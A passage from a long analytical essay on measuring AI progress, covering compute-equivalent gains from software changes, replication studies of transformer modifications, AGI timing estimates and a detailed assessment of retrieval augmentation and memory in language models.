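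In the first equation, $c$ is the model's capability, $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $s$ is a slope and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. In the second, $F$ is training compute, $k$ is the benefit of extra compute and $q$ is the quality of the software. To separate $k$ from $q$, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among leading models, $q$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a yearly factor of

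$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

The range is wide, from 1x to 50x, mostly because $k$ is uncertain and appears inside an exponential, which magnifies any error. The first two Llama families give 5x and 4x a year, while the third gives 20x, and Ho and colleagues can't explain the difference.

The Epoch AI post collects published estimates that range from about 1.1x to 300x a year. Its author calls the evidence shoddy and guesses 10x, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. The estimates suggest that progress is probably fast, but they are too imprecise to measure how much a single component contributes.

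### How architecture changes do under replication

Controlled experiments have found very few architectural changes worth 2x or 3x each, fewer than one might expect if software improves severalfold every year.

Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, asked why most proposed changes to the transformer had not been widely adopted. They tested more than 40 of these changes in one codebase, using a model with about 220 million parameters, and found that most did not improve performance. They suggested that many published gains depend on details of the original implementation or on the task for which the inventors proposed the change.

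Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They gave each design 1.2 billion parameters, the same data and training settings, and almost exactly the same amount of compute, then scored it on the average of 12 benchmarks. To estimate how large a difference could be luck, they also trained the baseline three times with different random seeds. Its scores varied with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

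Zhao and colleagues refer to 20 modifications, but one is the unmodified baseline. Of the other 19, seven were indistinguishable from the baseline, six were worse and six were apparently better. Testing 19 designs will probably produce some lucky results, and only two improvements remained after a standard correction for this. The better one, Softpick, sets weak attention weights to exactly zero. It raised the average score from 48.3% to 49.2%. The other, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

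Nobody tuned the training settings for each design in this comparison, so a change that needs a different learning rate, for example, looks worse than it would with tuning. But the result was the same as in 2021, even with a new set of ideas, a model at least five times larger and a better statistical test.

The experiment also showed that the choice of measure can matter more than the design. One modification, sigmoid attention, raised the loss only 2.4% above the baseline but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 points. A compute-equivalent gain calculated from the loss would have made the change look nearly harmless.

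Gains also overlap. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested common improvements, including better activation functions, normalization and optimizers (the rules for updating parameters), on small models. Most gave gains of less than 2x. Multiplying the separate gains of all the tested changes, including the move to transformers, gives 21.7x, but the measured total was 7.9x.

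Much of the missing progress probably came from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of them. With $10^{19}$ FLOPs, six years of better recipes gave a 3.7x gain, and six years of better data gave a 12x gain. The recipes covered optimizers and training schedules as well as architecture, so architecture alone accounts for less than 3.7x. This supports the complaint in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that forecasters mislead when they label all progress not explained by compute as algorithmic.

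Patel and Han acknowledge that their runs were small, that their tests were fairly easy, and that careful data selection may matter less for a large model, which has room to learn from poorer text. They also think the newer recipes were valuable chiefly because they made larger amounts of compute usable. Large training runs can become unstable or run out of memory, and a change that prevents this may show almost no gain in a small experiment.

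### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues treat a compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute rather than a fixed number. Their main example is the move from recurrent networks to transformers. A recurrent network reads text one fragment at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. The usual kind before 2017 was the long short-term memory network (LSTM).

They trained both designs at many sizes and fitted the loss of each with

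$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

The 1.9 is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The scaling exponent $\alpha$ measures how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the LSTM's compute gives the transformer's gain at compute $C$:

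$$g(C) = \left(\frac{A_{\text{LSTM}}}{A_{\text{tr}}}\right)^{1/\alpha_{\text{LSTM}}} C^{\,\alpha_{\text{tr}}/\alpha_{\text{LSTM}} - 1}.$$

With these exponents the power of $C$ is about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. If the exponents were equal, the power would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale. The measurements fit a power of about 0.39. The advantage was 7.9x at a loss the transformer could reach with about $10^{15}$ FLOPs, and 29x at a lower loss that took roughly 30 times as much compute.

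A second change whose benefit grows is a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. The influential Kaplan scaling rule of 2020 gave too little to data, and the Chinchilla rule of 2022 corrected it. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction was worth 3.7x at 2023 budgets.

They estimate that all the changes they considered made training 3,360 times as efficient by 2023 relative to an LSTM. The two scale-dependent changes account for a factor of about 1,300, or 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. Everything else accounts for a factor of 2.6, including an allowance of 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each fragment of text. Undoing four standard improvements made since 2017 barely changed the transformer's exponent.

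This would explain how progress can be fast while most modifications fail, but the numbers depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest models tested had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves by about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 budgets. If the gap between the two exponents is off by up to a quarter in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, and a better-tuned one might have a better exponent. The two changes account for most of the progress across these variations, so that conclusion is more reliable than the total.

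The gain also depends on the design chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* disputes the constant 2x and cites studies that estimate 7x at $10^{22}$ FLOPs and 20x at $10^{20}$, but the gain still depends on the reference design. Anyone judging a new component should compare it with the best current design, because comparison with an old one also counts the progress made in between.

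Small experiments can miss such gains. In the Tencent study, a combination of two changes was within the noise at 1.2 billion parameters but ranked first at 3 billion. Whether an equivariant layer keeps its advantage on large datasets also depends partly on scaling exponents.

### From a gain to a date

A forecaster who knows the yearly rate of software progress can calculate how long ordinary progress would take to match the gain from a component. The table's last column gives this time for a 3x gain, calculated from each central estimate.

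| Source | Basis | Yearly efficiency gain | Time to match a 3x component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small training runs with public recipes and data | 1.57x | 29 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1x | 18 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on older text datasets | 2.8x | 13 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 benchmarks | 6x | 7 months |
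| Epoch AI | One author's guess, including later training stages | 10x | 6 months |

Training budgets also grow, which shortens these times. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that compute grows 5x a year and that all other software progress adds 3x a year. Effective compute then grows 15x a year. If AGI arrives when effective compute reaches some threshold, a new component worth 3x brings the date forward by

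$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 15} \approx 0.4 \text{ years},$$

or about five months. The threshold itself drops out of the calculation, which is convenient because nobody knows it.

Five months is an upper limit on the time a component with a fixed gain can save. If the component is one of the discoveries that make up the usual 3x a year, the forecast already includes it and the date doesn't move. If another laboratory would have found it before the threshold, effective compute at that point is the same with or without the earlier discovery. The component then saves time only by reducing the compute that experiments need in the meantime.

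A gain that grows with scale saves more time than a fixed one. If the component's 3x gain grows with compute as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, then with budgets growing 5x a year, the gain rises by a factor of about 1.9 each year. Effective compute then grows 28x a year instead of 15x. If AGI would otherwise have been four years away, the component saves about 1.1 years.

The calculation is different if AGI requires ideas that researchers haven't found yet. Suppose it needs two, and each is equally likely to turn up at any time, with an expected wait of five years. If researchers look for both at once, the first discovery takes 2.5 years on average and the second takes another 5, for a total of 7.5. If they can't start looking for the second idea until they have the first, the total is 10 years. In either case, finding the first idea today cuts the expected wait to 5 years.

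So a missing idea saves 2.5 or 5 years here, compared with five months for the efficient component. The 2.5 years is an average. Finding the idea today saves nothing in the half of cases where it would have come first anyway, and an average of five years in the half where it would have come last. This is the same problem as with the hypothetical tally layer, except that the dates are uncertain.

### What published forecasts assume

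Most of the well-known models convert advances into an equivalent amount of compute. Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model estimates when developers will be able to afford the training compute that AGI needs, and its original median was around 2050. The Epoch AI post reports Scott Alexander's argument that this was perhaps more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated software progress. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the scenario *AI 2027* and the economic model GATE both assume that training efficiency improves smoothly and exponentially whatever the scale of compute. If most gains come from a few changes that depend on scale, those forecasts overestimate progress in any future where compute stops growing.

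Forethought illustrates the size of the effect with figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper. In those figures, the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400x with the actual growth in compute, but only 155x if training runs had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOPs.

Models of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software, make progress depend on research effort. Their central parameter is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If it is above 1, progress accelerates. Some of these models include the compute that researchers need for experiments, but the Epoch AI post's author knows of none that counts larger training runs as a source of software progress. He thinks this omission makes the models overstate the value of research. The models also tend to use the older estimate of 3x a year for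 software progress, which has the opposite effect.

The waiting assumption is harder to find in a fitted model. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, comes close to it when he describes the years from 2026 as a new age of research (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025), but that description includes no waiting times. The five-year waits in the example above are invented, and it is difficult to see what data could replace them, because nobody can count the missing ideas in advance.

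Forethought describes a case between the two, in which some ideas become useful only above a certain scale, so growing compute "unlocks" them. Even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's compute budgets, so it is hard to imagine the field missing transformers for long. If the remaining ideas are like that, the wait for them depends on compute growth, and finding one early saves less time than the five-year example implies. This seems the most plausible account of the transformer, but one case is weak evidence about future discoveries.

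### What compute cannot buy

Training compute does not capture many useful improvements. Some advances reduce the time or energy that training takes without changing the number of operations, and others make a model cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues add that several changes with small efficiency gains made training much more reliable.

The calculation fails more seriously when the old design stops improving. If no amount of compute would bring it to the new design's performance, step three has no answer, and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined or, informally, infinite.

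The gain from lasting memory, for example, depends on the test. In the storage test of Hendrycks and colleagues, a model that carries nothing over to the new session can't answer questions about the story, however much compute went into training it. A memory module that works would therefore have an infinite gain on this test. On the usual measure, the loss on ordinary text, the same module might have a gain of exactly 1, meaning no benefit.

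A score of zero is not enough to show that compute can't help. GPT-2 would have scored zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and so would its predecessor, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Later models solved such problems, so the early zeros reflected a test that was too hard for those models, rather than a permanent limit. The memory case is different because we know the model fails because nothing carries the story from one session to the next. A claim that a component supplies something compute cannot needs a known reason like this, or at least scores that stay flat as the old design grows across a wide range of sizes.

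## Judging retrieval augmentation

A language model that finished training in June can't know who won an election in November. Extra compute wouldn't help, because the result isn't in its training data, but a system that can look up the result can answer correctly. People agree that retrieval augmentation gives models access to newer information, but disagree about how much else it adds. That depends on how the retrieved text reaches the model.

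### How a passage reaches the model

Most systems use roughly the pipeline that Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing*:

1. Software splits the documents into chunks. Chunks of about 128 tokens suit question answering, and chunks of about 512 suit summarizing long documents.
2. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors. An index organizes the vectors so that a search doesn't have to check every one.
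3. When a question arrives, the embedding model converts it into a vector too, and the software ranks the chunks by how similar their vectors are to the question's.
4. The software adds the best few chunks to the context window, and the language model answers with them in view.

Keyword search can replace the embeddings. The standard method, BM25, scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight.

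Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. Their system doesn't put all the retrieved passages into one window. It works out how likely an answer is given each passage separately, then adds the results:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_{i} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1}).$$

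Here $x$ is the question, $z$ is a passage and $y_i$ is the $i$th fragment of the answer $y$. The retriever supplies $p_\eta(z \mid x)$, the weight of each passage, which grows with the similarity of the two vectors. The language model supplies $p_\theta$. Suppose the retriever finds two passages and weights them 0.7 and 0.3. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 given the first passage and 0.2 given the second, the answer's total probability is $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$.

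An answer sometimes needs facts from several passages, so Lewis and colleagues also tried a version that adds up the passages afresh for every fragment:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \prod_{i} \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1}).$$

If an answer consists of two names, one of two equally weighted passages might mention only the first name and the other only the second. If the model gives a name probability 0.9 when the passage mentions it and 0.1 when it doesn't, the original formula gives the answer a probability of $0.5 \times 0.09 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.09$, while the fragment-by-fragment version gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

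This version did better at writing questions for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which often combine two facts. One question, about Hemingway, named two of his novels. The passage about *The Sun Also Rises* had a large weight when the system began that title, but the weights evened out after the first fragment. The language model had learned the title in training and could finish it on its own, so retrieval had partly worked as a reminder of something already stored in the parameters.

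### A lookup before every word

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, connected the store to the model much more tightly. Their store has one entry for every position in a collection of text. Each entry pairs a vector for the preceding text with the word that came next. Before predicting a word, the system finds the 1,024 stored contexts closest to the current one and counts the words that followed them, giving closer contexts more weight:

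$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) \propto \sum_{(k_i, v_i) \in \mathcal{N}} \mathbf{1}[v_i = y]\; e^{-d(k_i,\, f(x))}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector for the current text, $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of nearest entries, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are an entry's vector and next word, and $d$ is the distance. The system then mixes this with the model's own prediction:

$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x).$$

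The best mixing weight $\lambda$ on their main Wikipedia benchmark was 0.25. To see the effect, suppose the model gives the right word a probability of 0.10 and a particular wrong word 0.30. Suppose also that there are only three neighbors, at distances 1, 2 and 3, and that the right word followed the nearest and the farthest while the wrong word followed the middle one. The neighbors' weights come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so

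$$p(\text{right}) = 0.25 \times 0.76 + 0.75 \times 0.10 \approx 0.26, \qquad p(\text{wrong}) = 0.25 \times 0.24 + 0.75 \times 0.30 \approx 0.29.$$

The right word is now more than two and a half times as likely as before. That is a big improvement in prediction, but a system that always picks the most likely word would still pick the wrong one.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured prediction by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Adding the store cut perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 on the Wikipedia benchmark with no further training. They also trained a model on 100 million fragments of Wikipedia and attached a store built from about 3 billion. That model reached 13.73, better than the 15.17 reached by the same design trained on all 3 billion without a store.

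These models also make it harder to say where the model ends and the store begins. An ordinary language model chooses its next word by comparing the vector for the current text with one vector for each word in its vocabulary. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) points out that searching the store is nearly the same calculation, with far more vectors to compare against. It is therefore partly a convention to count the vocabulary vectors as part of the model and the stored vectors as an attachment.

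### Models that write their own queries

In the basic pipeline, the search engine receives the user's question unchanged. Zhai calls this "heavy search", because the engine has to do most of the interpretation. He prefers "light search", in which the language model writes one or more queries and a plain keyword engine may be good enough. The model can also run a quick first search, read a few results, revise its query and repeat until it has what it needs.

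A model's ability to plan its searches matters when the answer to a question is spread across several sources. Suppose a user asks which actor starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. A single search may find only pages about one of the shows, but a model that plans its searches can look up both casts and compare them. A good answer then depends largely on the model's planning, so comparing results with search on and search off measures the combined effect of the search tool and the model's skill at using it.

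A system can also search its own records. The best evidence from 2026 comes from the ARC-AGI-3 games, where GPT-6 Astra's notes and, if the vendor's claim holds, Claude Opus 5's searchable log of boards replaced a good deal of memory within one task. Neither result shows whether a system that has played once plays better days later.

### What retrieval improves

Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. It answered 44.5% correctly using a language model with 400 million parameters. T5, a model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval, answered 34.5% correctly, or 36.6% with extra training aimed at factual recall. When human judges compared generated *Jeopardy!* questions, they found the version with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of cases and the version without it more factual in 7.1%.

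In ablations, the system scored 31.8% on Natural Questions with keyword search, 41.2% with a pretrained embedding search and 44.0% when the embedding of questions was trained along with the language model. Keyword search worked better for checking factual claims, perhaps because such claims usually name specific people and places.

In the most telling experiment, Lewis and colleagues updated a trained system's knowledge by replacing its Wikipedia index. They asked the system who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 holders, and with the 2018 Wikipedia it named 68% of the 2018 holders. When the index and the year didn't match, accuracy was 12% in one case and 4% in the other.

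How much training compute retrieval is worth depends on the test. For the office-holder questions, no amount would be enough, because training on old text can't teach a model who took office later. For predicting Wikipedia text, an experiment by Khandelwal and colleagues gives a rough lower bound. They trained a model on 3 billion fragments for 572,000 steps, twice as many as the original recipe used on a corpus about the size of their smaller one. The model trained on the smaller corpus still beat it when given a store. The store was therefore worth at least a doubling of training compute, assuming each step took the same compute and ignoring the single pass needed to build the store. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the post-training enhancements they surveyed were worth more than a 5x increase in training compute, but their survey also covered prompting, scaffolding and other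 methods, so the figure isn't an estimate for retrieval.

### Better recall without better reasoning

Developers usually treat lower perplexity as a sign that a model has improved at nearly everything. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested whether this holds when the improvement comes from retrieval from a datastore. They gave three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters two datastores like those Khandelwal and colleagues built. One held 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other held 200 million tokens from math textbooks.

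Each store lowered perplexity on text similar to its contents. On tasks that a model can mostly solve by matching patterns, such as deciding whether a review is positive, the stores often helped a little. On six tests of reasoning with world knowledge, the Wikipedia store lowered the score in 17 of 18 comparisons, even though two of the tests, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, use questions whose answers are in Wikipedia.

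Geng and colleagues write that the stores seem to hurt reasoning significantly, but their tables support a weaker claim. The typical loss in those 18 comparisons was under half a point, though some drops were larger. For example, the Wikipedia store lowered Llama 2's score on grade-school math problems from 14.8% to 12.1%. The evidence that the stores didn't help is stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

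They then made sure the correct answer was always among the retrieved neighbors. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 46.4% and perplexity fell from 113 to 9. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 25.1% to 49.9% and perplexity fell from 158 to 8. About half the answers were still wrong despite the large drop in perplexity. This matches the numerical example above, where the right word became much more likely without becoming the most likely.

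The result may not extend far beyond this kind of store, because a nearest-neighbor model only adjusts the odds of the next word and never reads the passages it finds. On the *Stargate* question, which comes from this study, the method found actors from one show but never combined the two casts. A model with both cast lists in its context window could compare them. Geng and colleagues have therefore shown a limit of one retrieval method, and demonstrated fairly cleanly that a system's recall can improve a great deal without its reasoning improving.

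### What a single vector cannot retrieve

The embedding search in the standard pipeline is also limited because it represents each document by one vector with a fixed number of dimensions, $d$. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how large $d$ must be for the search to return any combination of documents a user might want.

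Suppose there are $n$ documents, and that for every set of $k$ of them some query ranks exactly that set on top. All vectors have length 1, and each document in the set must outscore each document outside it by at least $2\gamma$. This margin protects the ranking against noise. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take two different sets, $S$ and $T$, with queries $u_S$ and $u_T$. Some document $i$ belongs only to $S$, and some document $j$ belongs only to $T$.
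2. The query $u_S$ scores $i$ above $j$ by at least $2\gamma$, and $u_T$ scores $j$ above $i$ by at least $2\gamma$. Adding these gives $\langle u_S - u_T,\ v_i - v_j\rangle \ge 4\gamma$, where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the documents' vectors.
3. Two vectors of length 1 differ by at most 2, so the two queries must be at least $2\gamma$ apart.
4. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius $1 + \gamma$. Volume grows as the $d$th power of the radius, which limits how many can fit.

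The number of possible sets is $\binom{n}{k}$, so

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, which Weller and colleagues consider about standard, the right side is $11^d$. Embeddings then need at least 12 dimensions to retrieve any 2 documents out of a million, which is no obstacle. They need at least 425 to retrieve any 100 out of a million, and at least 5,217 to retrieve any 1,000 out of 100 million. Most web-scale search uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

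The margin does a lot of the work in this theorem. If scores were exact and any difference counted, four dimensions would be enough to retrieve every pair from a collection of any size. One way is to give each document its own angle $t$ and the vector

$$v(t) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t).$$

For any two documents at $t_1$ and $t_2$, the function $(1 - \cos(t - t_1))(1 - \cos(t - t_2))$ is zero at those two and positive everywhere else. It equals a constant minus a weighted sum of the four coordinates, so a query with those weights ranks those two documents above all the others. But with 1,000 evenly spaced documents, some score gaps are below a billionth, too small for any practical system to rely on.

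Weller and colleagues also tried to measure the best any embedding model could do. They discarded the text and adjusted the vectors directly to make the rankings match the test answers, adding documents until the procedure could no longer get every pair right. A curve fitted to the results suggests that 1,024 dimensions would fail beyond about 4 million documents and 4,096 beyond about 250 million. These estimates are long extrapolations from small cases, and the four-dimensional construction shows that the breaking points depend on what the training procedure can find, not only on the number of dimensions. The estimates are still useful as practical warnings, since a real embedding model has to work from text and will probably do worse.

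To see whether real models have the problem, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a set of very easy questions, such as who likes apples, and documents, such as "Jon likes apples". For every pair in a small group of documents, some question has that pair as its answer. Even the leading embedding models did badly.

Ordinary benchmarks tend to miss this weakness because they test so few combinations of documents. QUEST, for example, has 325,000 documents and 20 correct ones per query. That allows about $7 \times 10^{91}$ different result sets, but QUEST tests only 3,357 queries. Users won't ask for every possible result set either, so the theorem is a reason to doubt claims that a search system can handle any request.

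The limits of single-vector retrieval are a weak argument against retrieval as part of an AGI. Weller and colleagues recommend using several vectors per document, or a slower model that reads the question and document together. A model that writes its own queries could also split a query into parts. For example, one query in the QUEST dataset asks for novels from 1849 or novels by George Sand, and the model could search for each and merge the lists.

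### The case that retrieval is a contortion

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that reliance on retrieval hides two separate weaknesses in a model's memory. This objection would apply even if search were perfect.

Retrieval augmentation can hide a model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training. "A Definition of AGI" gives 6 points for producing ideas and words fluently from memory and 4 for avoiding hallucinations (invented facts). In 2025, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each scored 4 for fluency and 0 for avoiding hallucinations. A sample question asks for Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place. A system with a search engine might answer correctly, but its parameters would be no more reliable than before.

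Hendrycks and colleagues consider the other weakness more serious. Current models have no lasting, continually updated memory of private interactions and changing circumstances. Developers can point a retrieval system at private documents, but Hendrycks and colleagues say its main function is still to fetch facts from a database. They don't think this can replace the integrated memory that real learning and long-term understanding require, and they warn that depending on retrieval could become a "fundamental liability" for AGI.

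They make a similar complaint about very long context windows, which developers use in place of long-term storage. Putting a whole codebase into the window is expensive and can overload the model's attention. The approach also fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

This is right as advice about testing, for the same reason that Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to decide test by test whether to allow tools. But the argument that retrieval is not progress also needs the premise that a general intelligence must have these abilities in roughly the form people have them.

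### Libraries, notebooks and chains of thought

Zhai makes a good case that an AGI would need retrieval to show where its claims come from, even if it had learned every document in existence. A model might learn to name the source of a claim, much as people can remember roughly where in a book they read something. But it might also make up the source, and a user who wants to check the claim still needs the original text. If an AGI with better memory would still need retrieval, then retrieval isn't only a workaround for bad memory.

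His case is less convincing on the second weakness. He counts recalling similar past cases as a retrieval task, but he says researchers have barely begun to study it and nobody yet understands how an agent should represent a past situation. He seems to agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that something important is missing in memory for experience, but he expects the missing part to be a kind of retrieval.

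People depend on external records too. Lewis and colleagues define the tasks they study as ones that humans couldn't reasonably do without an outside source of knowledge. A lawyer who checks a statute before giving advice is being careful, not showing signs of a bad memory. The comparison is limited because the lawyer also learns from each case and handles the next one better, an ability that doesn't come from the law library. A person with severe amnesia could use a diary to look up what happened on Tuesday but would still have amnesia.

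Chain-of-thought reasoning is the most awkward case for the idea of a contortion. It uses a model's skill at writing to make up for its weakness at solving hard problems in one go, which looks like a contortion by the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. Yet they graded GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which can switch to reasoning at length, and gave it 7 out of 10 for reasoning.

The amount of computation can't be what separates the two cases, because long chains of thought also require a lot of it. Whether a component sits inside or outside the model isn't a much better test. The stored vectors in a nearest-neighbor model do nearly the same job as the model's own output layer, and a future AGI might consist of several separate programs that are only intelligent together. Most cooperation between parts, including the parts of a brain, uses a strength in one part to cover a weakness in another.

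### Telling a module from a crutch

A better test is whether a component helps wherever the ability it stands in for is needed, as a module does, or only under a condition that has little to do with that ability, as a crutch does. For document search, the condition is that somebody has already written the answer down in a form that a query can find. Evaluators can test a component by choosing tasks that need the ability, removing the condition and measuring how much of the gain remains.

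Suppose an AI system helps an accountant every day for a month. On the last day, testers check three things:

- They ask which client postponed a meeting in the first week. If the system kept records, a search will find the answer.
- They ask for a report and see whether it follows a preference that the accountant mentioned once, two weeks earlier. Nothing in the request resembles the note about the preference, so a search based on the request may well miss it. Hendrycks and colleagues include a test like this, and they require the system to apply preferences without a reminder.
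- They check whether the system has become better at reconciling her accounts. No single record contains this skill. A search can help only if the system worked out the lesson at some point and wrote it down.

Current retrieval systems pass the meeting question but are unreliable on the preference, and retrieval alone does not help with the skill. Retrieval is therefore a real module for looking things up but only a workaround for learning from experience. Chain-of-thought does better because a model can produce useful steps for a problem that nobody has written about. A long context window passes only for information that fits in it.

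This test has weaknesses too. Someone has to decide which tasks need the ability, which brings back some of the disagreement over how to measure intelligence. The result can also change as systems improve. If a system became good at writing down general lessons and checking them before each job, an external notebook might pass all three parts of the accountant test. Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which recorded rules it had inferred, are a small step in that direction.

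### Memory in the weights

The adapter that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest for long-term storage would keep memories in the model's weights (another name for its parameters) instead of a store. The kind they mention is called LoRA. A layer of a model multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, $W$. The adapter leaves $W$ alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

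If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, the adapter holds 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. Training only the adapter therefore takes fairly few computing resources, and an engineer can remove the adapter later.

Unlike search, training an adapter could in principle give a system a skill that no single record contains, because training blends the effects of many examples. The change would then affect every later answer, without a query having to find it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest the adapter as a possibility but report no test of one.

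Khandelwal and colleagues directly compared storing new text for retrieval with training on it, although only for predicting text. Storing worked better when the new text was more Wikipedia, but not when it was novels. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on novels. Adding a store built from books lowered this to 20.47, but a model trained on books reached 11.89. Storage therefore seems to be a good way to add more of a kind of text the model already handles well, but a poor substitute for training on a new kind.

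Storing knowledge in the weights isn't enough to pass the accountant test either. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its smaller successor, for example, could use what they had learned about an ARC puzzle only when given that puzzle's identifier. Needing the identifier is a side condition, just as needing a written answer is for search.

Zhai expects that a model that keeps learning will need to review old material, because training on new text can bring back errors that earlier training had removed. He also proposes using retrieval to choose what a model should study next. Training on the retrieved documents would change the model permanently, whereas ordinary retrieval affects only the current answer. Choosing the documents would be hard, because a document's value depends on what the model already knows and which documents come before and after it.

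The two approaches already overlap. Wu and colleagues describe a method called parametric fusion, in which developers encode outside knowledge as a collection of adapters. When a question arrives, the system finds the most relevant adapters and merges them into the model. It searches as a retrieval system does, but it finds weight changes instead of a passage.

The table compares what the main kinds of memory can be expected to do. The entries are inferred from how each kind works, and only a few have direct experimental support.

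| What the task needs | Search over documents | Search over the system's own records | Changes to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact published this morning | Yes | Only if the system has already seen it | Only after more training |
| The source of a claim | Yes | Only for its own past | Unreliable |
| What a user said last month | No | Yes, if a query matches the record | Possible, but details may be wrong |
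| A preference to apply without a reminder | No | Only if something triggers the right search | Possible |
| A skill that improves with practice | No | Partly, if the system writes down good lessons | Possible, with a risk of losing older skills |

An AGI would probably benefit from having both weights and a separate store of text. Weights are a bad place for share prices or phone numbers, which must be exact and may soon change, but they hold skills better than a text store does. Lewis and colleagues also point out that people can read and edit a text store, which nobody can easily do with weights.

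### A verdict on each claim

An AGI will very likely include retrieval, because the world changes faster than anyone can retrain a model and users will want to check sources. But this is weak evidence that today's retrieval tools will last, since future systems may well drop the single-vector search that dominates current pipelines.

Retrieval makes systems modestly more general now. It lets a system answer questions about recent events and private documents, and makes it more accurate on obscure facts. Geng and colleagues' results give no reason to expect it to improve reasoning, although a model that reads and plans its searches may do better than the ones they tested. The gain also looks smaller under Burnell and colleagues' rule of giving people the same tools as the system, because a person with a search engine can look up the same facts.

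The bottleneck claim is true in a narrow sense, because only retrieval supplies current facts and checkable sources. It is false for the obstacle that Hendrycks and colleagues consider most serious, the lack of a memory that learns from experience. A system that only searches will repeat the same mistakes until somebody changes its data store or the model.

The claim that retrieval has brought AGI closer in time is the hardest to judge. If retrieval improved every ability as much as 5x more compute would, it would bring the date forward by about seven months at the illustrative growth rates used earlier for a 3x component. But its benefits are concentrated on factual questions, so the real figure must be much smaller. Other researchers would also probably have found the idea soon. The 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues cited two other recent systems, REALM and ORQA, that trained a language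 model together with a retriever. Retrieval could still affect the date indirectly by helping researchers find relevant work, or by choosing training data for a model that learns continually, but there is no reliable estimate of either effect.

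## Judging equivariant networks

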